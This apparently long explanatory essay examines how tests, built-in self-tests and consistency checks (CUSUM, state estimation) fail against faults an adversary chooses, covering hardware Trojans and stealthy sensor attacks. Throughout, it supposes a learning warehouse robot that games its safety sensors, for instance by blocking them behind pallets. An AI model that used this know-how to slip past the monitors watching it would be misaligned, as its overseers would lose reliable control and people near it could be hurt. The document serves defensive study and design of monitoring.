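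When tests are imperfect, the chance of detection can be very low. In one of Nan and Brahma's examples, there are two classes of five Trojans each, a test works half the time, and the buyer checks the more damaging class 72% of the time. The chance of catching any particular Trojan in that class is 0.72 × 1/5 × 1/2, or about 7%.

Unequal harms shift the mix towards the worse faults. Milošević, Dahan and colleagues (2019), in *A Network Monitoring Game with Heterogeneous Component Criticality Levels*, solved the game for sensors that monitor separate parts of a network, and their solution carries over to tests. Let w_j be the harm from fault j if it goes undetected, b the number of tests per cycle, and p the number of faults worth testing for. The tester should check each of those p faults with probability

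1 − V/w_j, where V = (p − b) / Σ(1/w_i),

and the sum runs over the same p faults. V is the expected harm. The formula makes every tested fault equally attractive, because the harm w_j times the chance of missing it always comes to V.

With harms of 10, 5 and 5 and one test per cycle, the expected harm V is 2/(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 4. The tester checks the worst fault 60% of the time and the others 20% each. Because the worst fault is tested most often, the agent picks it only 20% of the time and the others 40% each. Overall detection is 28%, lower than the 33% from uniform testing. A tester who cares about harm should still accept the lower percentage, because uniform testing would let the agent choose the worst fault every time and cause an expected harm of 6.7 instead of 4.

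Some faults aren't worth testing for. If the harms are 10, 5 and 2, the best mix checks the first two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and never checks the third. Choosing either of the first two then gives an expected harm of about 3.3, so an agent trying to do damage has no reason to choose the third, which does only 2. This result assumes the agent is trying to do harm. The warehouse robot minimizes measured cost, so it might choose a mild fault that an attacker would ignore, and w_j would have to reflect what the agent gains as well as what people lose.

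Randomising tests matters most for faults that the agent can start and stop. A device that rotates through its three tests in a fixed order finds a permanent fault within three cycles, whereas one that picks tests at random still hasn't found it after ten cycles about 2% of the time. But an agent that can predict the rotation can end a temporary fault before the relevant test runs. The proximity sensor's self-test is also predictable, since it runs exactly once a minute. A 15-second fault that starts just after one test is over before the next. If tests came at unpredictable times, still averaging one a minute, they would catch such a fault about 22% of the time, whenever it started.

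All of this assumes that some test can detect the fault. Milošević and colleagues explicitly assume that every component can be monitored from at least one place. A fault with c_i = 0 for every test still has c_i = 0 under any random mix of those tests. If such a fault does a harm of 10, the agent chooses it and the expected harm is 10 under any schedule. For the slow bias, the remedy is a new test, such as one that compares the target's reading with a value stored at the factory instead of with the previous minute's reading.

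A new test isn't always possible. In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov consider networks of computers in which the only evidence is the messages they exchange. They divide all possible faults into four classes and prove that a general method of detection exists for two of them: sending messages that a correct computer would not send, and failing to send messages that it would. In their example, two computers each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds the numbers and passes on the total. A total of 23 proves that something is wrong, though it doesn't identify the faulty computer. If the total were wrong but equal to 15, a recipient who saw nothing else couldn't detect the error. The proof depends on the kinds of evidence available, so extra instruments could make more faults detectable, but a better test schedule could not.

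### Arbitrary faults and attackers

An obvious response is to stop listing faults and assume that a broken component may do anything. Computer scientists call this the *Byzantine* failure model, and the group of four computers in Powell's example relies on it. Such a group may seem secure, since "anything" includes whatever an attacker might choose.

In *Byzantine failures and security: Arbitrary is not (always) random*, Gärtner (2003) warns against using the Byzantine fault model for network security. Researchers introduced the model for severe hardware faults in aircraft control systems, and others later applied it to security. Gärtner objects that the model doesn't address secrecy. He also objects that an attacker makes it hard to estimate assumption coverage, the probability that the designers' assumptions hold. The model allows a faulty computer to do anything, but it limits how many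 computers may be faulty. Engineers can use failure rates to estimate the chance that hardware faults stay within that limit, but the estimate is difficult to make when an attacker is present.

Suppose each of the four computers has a 1% chance of failing during a mission. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail, which defeats the group, is about 0.06%. But if all four run the same software and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a hole in it, the attacker can use that hole on every computer, so the group's chance of failure is 1%, the same as for a single computer. Designers of Byzantine systems know about this problem. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015), a commentary on a well-known design by Castro and Liskov, reports that Castro and Liskov assume independent failures and say that ensuring independence under malicious attack takes extra steps, such as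 running different software on each machine.

Using different software helps less than one might hope. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) reports that even without an attacker, experiments found strongly correlated failures among separately developed versions of a program. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses, but claims of independence are rarely if ever correct. The combined systems were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

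Gärtner proposes a method for estimating the reliability of a Byzantine-tolerant system that takes the attacker's strength as an explicit input. Suppose the four computers are diverse enough that an attacker must succeed against each one separately. If the chance of success is 10% per computer, the group fails about 5% of the time, which is better than a single computer. If it is 50%, the group fails 69% of the time, which is worse. The crossover is at about 23%. Whether the extra computers help therefore depends on the attacker, and a single reliability figure would not show this. β has a similar role in the coverage formula.

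Later work extends the question to industrial protection systems. *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks* treats a successful attack as adding conditions under which the software fails. It compares independent attacks on two redundant channels with attacks synchronised across both, and evaluates how well patching and periodic cleaning work in each case.

### What the percentage is still good for

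Littlewood and Strigini object to a stronger claim by some security specialists that probability has no place where failures are deliberate. They argue that "deliberate" describes how a failure comes about, but the system's owner still doesn't know when the next successful attack will occur, and probability is the right tool for that uncertainty. They concede that the numbers can be hard to get. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data, but extrapolating from statistics to a one-off attack by a hostile government is close to impossible.

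This seems right, and it means q_i is a sensible quantity even when nobody can estimate it well. Littlewood and Strigini also say that once intruders discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, a pattern the smooth β curve leaves out. Coverage under selection could then stay near 99% for months, drop to almost nothing within days of the discovery, and recover after the repair. A yearly average would not show these changes.

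Accidental faults still occur when an agent chooses others. For example, wires still break in a warehouse where robots have learned to hide behind pallets, and 99% remains a fair estimate of coverage for those breaks, within the limits of the worksheet. If the agent chooses a share s of all dangerous faults and the tests miss all the chosen ones, overall coverage is 0.99 × (1 − s). That is about 98% if the agent chooses one dangerous fault in a hundred, and about 89% if it chooses one in ten.

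Dropping the tests for common faults to make room for tests of rare, selectable ones would therefore be a mistake. Without its stuck-high test, the proximity sensor's coverage of accidental faults would fall from 99% to 59%. An agent able to cause a stuck-high fault would also have another undetected fault to choose from.

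## How can an altered circuit pass its built-in self-test?

The proximity sensor's self-test misses the slow bias because it doesn't test for it. A chip's self-test can also miss a fault that it does exercise. It can run the faulty circuit, get hundreds of wrong output bits and still report a pass, because the chip stores only a short summary of the correct output, and many wrong outputs have the same summary.

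### How a chip tests itself

The parts of a chip that compute, as opposed to those that store data, often have a *logic built-in self-test*. Li, Carlsson and colleagues (2015), in *Logic BIST*, describe the usual arrangement:

1. A pattern generator on the chip produces a long series of test inputs. They look random, but the series is the same whenever the generator starts from the same value.
2. The circuit under test processes these inputs.
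3. A compactor combines all the outputs, as they arrive, into one short number called the *signature*, typically 32 bits long.
4. The chip compares this signature with a stored one that belongs to a sound circuit. If they match, the circuit passes.

Storing all the test data would take too much memory, perhaps several gigabits for a design with millions of logic gates. The test circuitry usually takes up 1% of the chip's area or less. Many cars run built-in self-tests on their engine, brake and airbag electronics every time the driver turns the car on.

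A fault can pass this test in two ways. First, the test inputs may never make the fault affect the output. In an example from Li and colleagues, 20,000 pseudo-random inputs detect about 96% of stuck-at faults in an eight-core processor, and more of them add very little. Adding 160 specially calculated inputs raises this to 99%. Second, the output may be wrong but still have the right signature, which is called *aliasing*.

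### Why a random fault rarely aliases

Suppose the test produces L bits of output and the signature has k bits. There are 2^L possible outputs but only 2^k signatures. The usual compactors spread the outputs evenly, so each signature belongs to 2^(L−k) outputs. One of the outputs with the correct signature is the correct output, which leaves 2^(L−k) − 1 wrong ones that pass. There are 2^L − 1 wrong outputs altogether. If a fault is equally likely to produce any of them, its chance of passing is

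(2^(L−k) − 1) / (2^L − 1) ≈ 2^−k.

With a 32-bit signature, the chance that a faulty output produces the correct signature is about 1 in 4.3 billion. The pseudo-random inputs miss 4% of stuck-at faults on the eight-core processor, a share about 170 million times larger, so an engineer who worries only about accidents has no reason to lengthen the signature.

But even if only a fraction 2^−k of wrong outputs pass a k-bit signature check, that can still be a huge number of outputs. With 512 bits of output and a 32-bit signature, the number has 145 digits. Somebody who chooses the fault needs only one that produces any of these outputs, and can check candidates in a simulator before touching a chip. Once found, that fault passes every time. For a selected fault, 2^k is therefore a guide to how long the search takes, but the chance of passing is no longer 2^−k.

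*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) gives a toy example small enough to check by hand. A 4-bit random number generator receives eight test inputs, and a compactor reduces its 32 output bits to a 4-bit signature. If one of the generator's four memory cells is stuck at 0, five of the eight outputs are wrong, but the signature is 0101 with or without the fault. Each of the four cells could be stuck at 0 or at 1, which gives eight faults to try. If each has an independent 1 in 16 chance of leaving the signature unchanged (aliasing), the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

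### A weakened random number generator

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) did the same thing at a realistic size by altering a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to make encryption keys, which must be hard to guess.

In this design, a physical noise source supplies random bits to a digital section. The last stage of that section holds a 128-bit internal key and a 128-bit counter. It encrypts the counter under the key with AES, a standard cipher, to produce a 128-bit random number. An attacker has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing that number.

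Becker and colleagues fixed all 128 bits of the internal key, and all but n bits of the counter, at constants they chose. Each 128-bit output then depends on only n random bits, and anyone who knows the constants can list all 2^n possibilities. When n = 32, there are about 4.3 billion, compared with 3.4 × 10^38 in the unaltered design. Paar (2022), one of Becker's co-authors, estimated in the talk *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans* that trying them all takes a few seconds. The change altered only the dopants, the impurities that determine how each part of the silicon conducts, and added no wires or transistors.

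The chip tests this section whenever it powers up. It disconnects the noise source and feeds in a fixed, known series of bits. It then compresses the last four outputs, 512 bits in all, into a 32-bit checksum and compares that with a value built into the hardware. Next it reconnects the noise source and checks that the source is random enough. The altered design passes this second check easily because the altered part comes after the noise source and doesn't affect it.

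The constants had to produce the right checksum to pass the first check. At n = 32, the 224 fixed bits allow 2^224 possible sets of constants, of which roughly one in 2^32 should work. Becker and colleagues estimate that the search takes 2^32/2 tries on average, or about 2.1 billion, and say that simulation makes this easy. (The average is 2^32 if the tries are independent, but a factor of two hardly matters here.) At an assumed million simulations per second, the search would take 36 minutes. About half of the 512 output bits should be wrong in a design that passes, because AES scrambles its input so thoroughly.

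Becker and colleagues also considered disabling the self-test's error signal, but decided against it because a self-test that never reports a defect might arouse suspicion. In their version, the self-test still catches manufacturing defects and ageing, so its coverage of accidental faults would look normal in any failure statistics.

Intel had good reason to leave out the usual test connections, since an attacker could use them to read secrets from the chip. But without them, the self-test was the only functional test of this section.

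### Why the output looked random

Becker and colleagues also ran the altered generator at n = 32 through a statistical test suite published by NIST, the US standards institute, and it passed all 15 tests. The tests check a sequence, typically of a million bits, for patterns such as too many ones or too many long runs.

AES output looks patternless even if the inputs differ in only a few bits. Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, points out that standard cryptographic algorithms pass these statistical tests even with no secret starting value, and so with no security. The tests can detect obvious patterns in a sequence, but they can't measure how hard it is to guess for somebody who knows how the generator works.

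A test for repeated outputs would have found the weakness at n = 32, given enough outputs. A million bits contain about 7,800 outputs of 128 bits each, and with only 4.3 billion possible outputs, the chance of a repeat among 7,800 is about 0.7%. Among 77,000 outputs it is about 50%, whereas a sound generator would practically never repeat. Paar suggests a similar check for a later hardware Trojan that also relies on 32 random bits, but adds that the tester must be expecting that Trojan. The attacker can also respond by choosing a larger n. At n = 64, the tester would need about 5 billion outputs for a 50% chance of a repeat.

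In 2022, NIST decided to revise the documentation for its statistical test suite, in particular to reject the suite's use for assessing cryptographic generators. *Statistical testing of random number generators and their improvement using randomness extraction* (2024) describes the tests as useful for detecting a failure, but says a pass guarantees nothing. It also cites a finding that truly uniform data have an 80% chance of failing at least one of the NIST sub-tests, so rejecting every generator that fails even one would exclude most of the good ones.

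### How realistic is the demonstration?

This was a research demonstration on a design derived from Intel's, although some later papers, including the one by Li and colleagues, call it an attack on Intel's processor. Nobody found an altered chip in the field. Becker and colleagues say that no hardware Trojans had been reported in practice, and Paar said as late as 2022 that every example came from academia. The lack of cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a well-made Trojan is hard to find, but it also gives no reason to think that such changes are common.

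The demonstration assumes an attacker who can change the chip during manufacturing, such as a dishonest factory, and who knows the design and its test. In the slides for their talk, Becker and colleagues say that getting this knowledge is probably the limiting factor in practice. They had an advantage because detailed information about Intel's design and its testing was public.

They also claimed that the change was practically invisible to optical inspection. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants, although the layer that must be imaged can take up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. This inspection also destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample.

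Visual inspection can also miss an altered circuit if the attacker chooses the alteration carefully. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied electron-microscope images of chips from four generations of manufacturing. Earlier researchers had swapped some of the chips' standard building blocks for others without looking for close matches, and the new comparison method found every swap. But all four generations also had blocks that look the same in these images but do different things. Most such pairs are inversions, in which one block outputs 1 where the other outputs 0. An attacker who swaps only within these pairs gets past an inspection that catches careless swaps. More sensitive imaging might separate some of the pairs, but it would be expensive for a whole chip. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers of high-security chips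 avoid the look-alike blocks, which they expect to add very little overhead.

### Varying the self-test

Dubrova and colleagues propose two changes to the self-test. Both keep the test inputs unknown until manufacturing is finished, so an attacker at the factory has no test inputs to simulate.

In the first, the pattern generator's starting value depends on a key. After manufacturing, the chip's user or a trusted third party picks the key, calculates the matching signature by simulation and programs both into the chip. If the toy generator's test starts one step further along the same series of inputs, a sound circuit now gives the signature 1011, while the circuit with the stuck cell gives 1100 and fails.

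This requires some permanent memory for the key and the signature, plus the extra programming step. The key doesn't have to stay secret afterwards, because the factory can no longer change the circuit. If the chip goes away for repair, its owner can program a new key when it comes back.

Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2014) calculate in *Keyed Logic BIST for Trojan Detection in SoC* that an attacker would need 2^127 tries on average to guess a 128-bit key. That overstates the protection, because with a 32-bit signature, a change made without knowing the key still has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing, though those odds are good for the defender. The key makes 2^−k a meaningful probability again for a k-bit signature, because the attacker has to commit to one alteration instead of trying billions in a simulator.

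In the second proposal, an off-chip central system sends each device a new starting value for every test and checks the signature the device returns. This makes testing unpredictable, like the random choice of tests in the previous section, but here the inputs within a test vary. Different inputs exercise different parts of the circuit, so coverage of accidental faults may also rise. Repeating the test with new inputs also makes aliasing much less likely. If a fault disturbs the output in each of ten tests independently, its chance of passing all ten with 32-bit signatures is 2^−320.

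This approach requires extra network traffic and a central system that can store or calculate all the signatures. Dubrova and colleagues also suggest a version for devices that receive data faster than they send it. In this version, the central system sends the expected signature along with the starting value, and the device replies only "passed" or "not passed". This seems like a poor choice against deliberate changes, because an altered device could reply "passed" every time.

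Neither proposal helps if the circuit's outputs are correct. Becker and colleagues built a second Trojan that changed no outputs. It made part of an encryption circuit draw nearly twice as much power for certain inputs, so someone who knew about the change could work out the secret key by measuring power consumption. No test that checks only outputs can find this, however unpredictable its inputs. Many other Trojans stay dormant until a particular trigger arrives, so they would pass any self-test that didn't include it. Dubrova and colleagues acknowledge that no single method protects against every kind of Trojan.

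### Longer signatures

A more recent design also lengthens the signature, to 256 bits. In *Secure Software/Hardware Hybrid In-Field Testing for System-on-Chip*, Mulhem, Ewert and colleagues (2024) replace the usual compactor with a keyed hash function, a cryptographic algorithm that turns data of any length into a fixed-length number that depends on a secret key. They give each chip its own key and put the aliasing probability at 2^−128. A search of that size is infeasible, and without the key an attacker can't calculate which signature a given output would produce.

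In a trial design, the hash circuit and pattern generator took 7.56% of the logic elements and 4.06% of the registers. That is well above the 1% of chip area that Li and colleagues give for a conventional self-test, although many chips already contain a hash circuit that the test could share. The processor schedules each test for when the part being tested is idle, and the test can run entirely on the chip or with a remote tester.

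Mulhem and colleagues mainly wanted to stop outsiders from extracting secrets through the test circuitry, and they didn't test their method against Trojans. They simulated stuck-at faults at every location in eleven benchmark circuits and found no aliasing. That result is weak evidence about deliberately chosen faults, because a 32-bit signature would very likely have done as well, producing only about 0.0002 aliases on average even among a million random faults. The better argument for the method is that nobody knows a practical way to find two outputs with the same hash. Still, a longer signature only guarantees that the tested outputs are right, so a fault that the test inputs never exercise still passes.

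### Fixed, known and short

Becker's search worked because the self-test was fixed, known in advance, and compressed its results into a short checksum. A circuit can pass such a test without having the property the test is meant to check. Because the test was fixed, one successful search was enough for every later power-up. Because the attacker knew the test, the failed attempts took place in a simulator, where nobody saw them, and the short checksum kept their number down to a few billion.

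The same weakness can exist without any compression circuit. The proximity sensor's self-test uses a target at one fixed distance and gives a yes-or-no result. A sensor that reads correctly at that distance but overestimates how far away people are at other distances would pass the test every minute for years. Moving the target to an unpredictable distance for each test would make it much harder for such a sensor to pass.

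A fixed key would hinder a learning agent no more than a secret test manual would, because the learner, unlike the dishonest factory, keeps acting after someone has set the key. The second proposal, which changes the test inputs every time, is therefore more useful against a learner.

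## How far can a false reading drift before a consistency check notices?

A self-test examines a sensor only on the inputs the test supplies. A *consistency check* compares the sensor's ordinary readings with the predictions of a model or another sensor. If a water tank's inlet is open, its outlet is closed and the reported level stays flat, something is wrong with the valves, the sensor or the model. A sensor can't pass such a check just by being right on one test input. But every check has to tolerate some noise, and the error in a false reading can grow undetected within that tolerance.

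### Residuals and running totals

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, describe the usual arrangement. At each time step k, a model predicts a reading, ŷ_k, from earlier readings and from the commands that the controller has sent to the machinery. The *residual* is the size of the gap between this prediction and the actual reading, y_k:

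r_k = |y_k − ŷ_k|

Here r is a residual, not a reward. A *stateless test* looks at one residual at a time and raises an alarm if r_k > τ, where τ is a threshold. A *stateful test* also takes past residuals into account. A standard one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running total S that starts at zero:

S_{k+1} = max(0, S_k + r_k − δ)

CUSUM raises an alarm when S exceeds its own threshold, then resets S to zero. The allowance δ is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so noise alone rarely makes S large.

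Suppose the warehouse robot's proximity sensor takes one reading per second, both thresholds are 10 cm and δ is 2 cm. A steady residual of 3 cm never sets off the stateless test. It adds 1 cm per reading to the CUSUM total, which passes 10 cm at the eleventh reading.

An adversary who knows these settings can do the same arithmetic. Suppose the robot and a nearby person both stand still, so the model predicts the same distance as in the last reading. Under the stateless test, the reported distance can grow by 10 cm every second without an alarm, reaching an error of 6 m after a minute. Under CUSUM, it can jump by 12 cm once and then grow by only 2 cm per second, reaching an error of 1.3 m after a minute.

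The error keeps growing in both cases because each prediction starts from the last reading, which is already false. A correct second sensor would stop that. The stateless test would then cap the total error at 10 cm, and CUSUM would eventually raise an alarm for any lasting error above 2 cm.

The proximity sensor's self-test has this flaw too. If it tolerates a change of 1 cm from one minute to the next, a slow bias could reach 14 m in a day. Comparing each reading with a stored factory value instead would limit the bias to 1 cm, at least at the target's distance.

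### Why agreeing sensors can all be wrong

Comparing sensors with one another, or letting several of them vote, works only if enough of them are right. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, show how completely the comparison can fail. A grid's control centre can't measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the state of the grid from many meters. In a simplified linear model, the readings are

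z = Hx + e.

In the model z = Hx + e, z lists the meter readings and x lists the unknown state variables, such as voltage angles. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state, and e is measurement error. There are more meters than unknowns, so the control centre uses weighted least squares to find the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. It suspects bad data if the misfit, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

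Now let an attacker choose any error c for the estimate (c is not a safety cost here) and add a = Hc to the readings. The least-squares estimate is x̂ = Kz, where K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW and W gives more weight to more accurate meters. Multiplying out shows that KH is the identity matrix, so the new estimate is

K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c.

The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

the same as before. The size of c has dropped out, so the error can be as large as the attacker likes, and no threshold can separate the false readings from the original ones. CUSUM doesn't help either because it adds up the same residuals. A model that also predicts how fast the state can change might catch a sudden jump, though probably not a gradual one.

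The warehouse robot gives a smaller example. Suppose that a proximity sensor and a camera both measure the distance to a person who is about 2 m away, and that the software trusts them equally:

| Readings | Estimate | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m and 2.1 m | 2.05 m | 0.07 m |
| 3.0 m and 2.1 m (one sensor wrong) | 2.55 m | 0.64 m |
| 3.0 m and 3.1 m (both wrong by 1 m) | 3.05 m | 0.07 m |

The check catches the smaller error in the estimate and misses the larger one.

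The attack on the grid requires knowing H, perhaps by breaking into the control centre, and altering the right meters or their messages. Liu and colleagues concede that a grid's configuration is generally hard to obtain. But in a standard test model with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to put a specific error into one state variable usually needed to compromise only 10 meters.

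The operator can block this attack without protecting every meter, as long as the protected meters are enough to determine the whole state by themselves. Hc has to be zero at every meter the attacker can't alter. If those meters determine the whole state, c must also be zero and the attack can't work.

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that count how many components an attacker must compromise to stay hidden, and treat a low count as a sign that an attack is more likely. In one 14-node power grid, an attack on a generator needs between 2 and 6 additional compromised components to leave the residual unchanged, depending on the generator. One version of the count changes drastically when the system's parameters change, so a grid that is secure in one configuration may not be secure after a small local network disconnects.

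A learner can produce an error of the form Hc without knowing H. With two sensors that measure the same distance, anything that shifts both readings equally has this form. The tall pallet has much the same effect if it blocks both the proximity sensor and the camera, since both then read "nobody near". Adding a third sensor at the same height would not help much, because a single action by the robot could still affect all three.

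### From 100% detection to 0%

Urbina and colleagues ran their experiments on a room-sized water-treatment plant with six stages. In one stage, when the pH sensor reads above 7.05, a controller turns on a pump that adds acid. It turns the pump off when the sensor reads below 6.95. If the pH falls below 5, the water damages the filter membranes and pipes downstream.

In one experiment, an attacker intercepted the sensor's messages and reported a falsely high pH, so the pump kept running. The stateless and stateful tests both detected this, each with a false-alarm probability of 0.01. In another attack, the pump ignored commands to turn off while reporting that it was off, and only the stateful test raised an alarm. The stateful test also easily caught several random attacks, for a detection rate of 100%.

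None of these attacks adapted to the detector. Urbina and colleagues therefore consider an adversary who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always sends the most harmful reading that won't raise an alarm. If the operator lowers the threshold, the adversary recalculates. The detection rate is therefore 0% by construction for every detector, good or bad, so it can't be used to compare them. Worst-case coverage under selection has the same limitation, since it is zero whether the undetected fault is harmless or lethal.

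Less extreme tests on the same plant also show how much detection rates depend on the attacks chosen. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit by Cho and colleagues in which consistency rules learned from the plant's past data flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 recorded attacks. The rules missed attacks on stages without meters and attacks that stayed within normal noise. *Time Constant* (2024) applied CUSUM to the time that valves and pumps take to switch, and detected at least 80% of attacks of four types but a smaller share of other types.

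### Measuring the harm that goes undetected

Urbina and colleagues plot two quantities as the threshold varies, instead of reporting a detection rate. The vertical axis shows the largest deviation that an undetected attack causes per unit of time, measured, for example, in pH units per minute. The horizontal axis shows the expected time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

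The time between false alarms is a clearer measure than the false-alarm rate, which can mislead about how often alarms occur. A rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes if the detector makes one decision per second, but about every 17 hours if it makes one per minute.

Three models were compared for the pH stage, all with the stateful test, using ten undetected attacks of about four minutes each. Against the best, a detailed nonlinear model, the adversary would need over 5 minutes to push the pH below 5. Against a simpler nonlinear model and a linear one, it would take less than 3 minutes. An even simpler linear model had been good enough to detect 100% of the ordinary attacks, so those tests did not show that the model was a weak point. No model could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely, and a better one gives the operators only a couple of extra minutes to find the problem in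 some other way.

The other main experiment used a tank that overflows at 1.1 m. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, so the attacker has to hide 0.3 m of water by making the reported level rise more slowly than the real one. The model was simple and accurate because the change in level follows directly from the flow in and out. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. With the stateless test, a large amount of water could spill unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. With the stateful test, a threshold that gave about 170 minutes between false alarms prevented a spill. The 170-minute figure is a rough estimate because it comes from an eight-hour run without attacks, which would have contained only about three false alarms.

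The stateful test also did better on data from a large working water utility in the United States and in simulations of a power grid, although most of the earlier proposals that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used stateless tests. In the utility's data, a model that used the correlation between two signals left less room for deviation than a model of one signal, but only if the attacker controlled just one of the two.

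In the grid simulations, the type of controller made a large difference when the attacker controlled the machinery instead of the sensors. A controller that responds to accumulated error brought the frequency back to 60 Hz despite the attack. It did not help in the long run against false sensor readings, presumably because it was correcting the false value instead of the true one.

### Could this replace a coverage percentage?

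For faults that an agent selects, the deviation measure has two advantages over a coverage percentage. It doesn't need a list of fault modes, because any false reading has to get past the check, whatever caused it. It is also in physical units, so a designer can use it to set a safety margin, which a figure like 99% doesn't allow. If the warehouse robot's safety penalty starts at 1 m from a person and an undetected false reading can be off by at most 10 cm, the designer can start the penalty at 1.1 m and keep the original protection.

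It doesn't replace diagnostic coverage for accidental faults, and it needs a separate calculation for each quantity that matters.

More seriously, the experiments don't establish a true upper limit. Urbina and colleagues tested attacks that maximise the deviation at each step, but a different attack might do more harm over the whole period. Their adversary also never sets off an alarm, whereas real detectors produce false alarms that an attacker could hide among.

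In *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*, Gualandi and Papadopoulos (2023) simulate attacks on a weight on a spring, including attacks that cause some alarms. They tuned the CUSUM detector to give a false alarm about every 30 readings, or every 1.5 seconds. The best attack that caused no alarms moved the weight by 14.4 units. An attack that caused 10 alarms in 330 readings, about as many as noise would produce, moved it by 15.45. The no-alarm figure was supposed to be the worst case, and the second attack exceeded it, though only by about 7%.

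They also propose a measure called *transparency*, the percentage of the maximum possible harm that an attacker can still cause with the detector in place. In their example, reducing transparency to 10% meant accepting a false alarm at least every 3 seconds. No human operator could respond to alarms that often, so some other system would have to watch them.

CUSUM has one practical advantage. According to *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025), an attacker who wants to stay just below the threshold has to know the current running total, which systems don't usually transmit. But Gualandi and Papadopoulos show that if the attacker can tolerate some alarms, not knowing the starting total causes at most one more alarm.

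### Proven limits

Recent work in control theory derives limits that hold for every undetected attack of a given kind, instead of testing sample attacks. In *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) calculate how far the estimated state can be from the true one when all the sensor readings are false and the attacker only has to keep the residual below the threshold.

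In the paper's main example, this error is at most 1.22 in normal operation and at most 19.37 under attack, with the alarm threshold just high enough to rule out false alarms. The paper's simulation used a safety filter, a program that overrides dangerous commands. When the filter's safety margin was based on the smaller number, false readings steered the system into an unsafe state without setting off an alarm. A margin based on the larger number kept the system safe, but it was about 16 times as wide, which could make many machines useless.

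Lowering the threshold reduces only part of the limit. About 14.4 of the 19.37 is proportional to the threshold, so cutting the threshold by a quarter would reduce the limit to about 15.8. The other 5 or so comes from ordinary disturbances, which the system can no longer correct because it has no true readings. Even a threshold of almost zero would therefore leave the limit four times as high as in normal operation. Stafström and colleagues also redesign the *observer*, the part that turns readings into an estimate, so that false readings affect the estimate less. This narrows the gap but typically makes the estimate less accurate when there is no attack.

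These limits are finite only if errors in the system die away without correction. In an unstable system, the attacker can make the error as large as it likes. Errors in a vehicle's position don't die away either, because nothing pulls the vehicle back if it is a metre off course.

Hassan and Sandberg (2025), in *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback*, prove a related result for detectors that monitor the controller's commands. Many control loops contain *integrators*, parts that add up their input over time. A vehicle has two in a row, because force accumulates into speed and speed into distance. Suppose a loop has q integrators and a false reading grows in proportion to t^a, where t is time. Under certain conditions on the controller, the false reading changes the commands by only a limited amount if a ≤ q, and the change fades to zero if a < q.

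If a vehicle's reported position drifts at a constant speed, the controller makes the vehicle drift the other way to compensate. Without friction, moving at a constant speed takes no extra force, so after a while the commands look normal even though the vehicle keeps getting further from where it should be. A detector that watched only the commands would not limit how far the vehicle could drift.

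Some researchers accept that certain attacks will go undetected and try to make them less harmful. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) designs the detector to minimise the damage from attacks it misses instead of maximising the number it catches. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) redesigns the controller to shrink the range of states that undetected false readings can lead to.

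Operators can also calculate how large a hidden error could be while the system runs. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) simulated a chemical reactor whose level sensor drifted slowly under an attack. The reactor overflowed 34 hours after the attack began, and the residual never set off an alarm. Their system continually checks whether an undetected attack could bring the reactor from its present state to an unsafe one, and warns the operators if so. The warning doesn't mean an attack is happening. A mobile robot could use the same calculation to slow down whenever the largest possible hidden error would put a person within reach.

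### Which sensors can the agent reach?

All these limits depend on what the attacker controls. Anand and colleagues describe a *covert attack*, in which an attacker with control of both the machinery and the sensors alters the commands and subtracts the effect from the readings. With perfect knowledge of the system, the attacker can leave the residual unchanged and cause unlimited harm. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limitation.

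The most direct remedy is to use sensors that the attacker can't alter. The defence in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) relies on a set of these secure sensors. The paper assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system and keeps each deviation within the detector's tolerance.

The warehouse robot probably needs such a sensor more than a water tank does. The flow in and out of a tank determines its level, so a good model leaves little room for a false reading. But no equation predicts where a person will walk next, so "nobody near" is plausible at almost any moment, and a model of the robot's own motion will rarely contradict it. The check would need something like a ceiling camera, which the robot can't block by choosing a different route.

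## Do optimizing agents exploit gaps in measurement in practice?

Researchers devised most of the attacks described so far to see whether they would work. Finding out whether agents exploit gaps in measurement without being asked is harder, because it requires a second record of what happened that the agent can't influence. For air pollution, satellites provide that record by measuring the haze over the places where ground monitors stand, including on days when those monitors are off.

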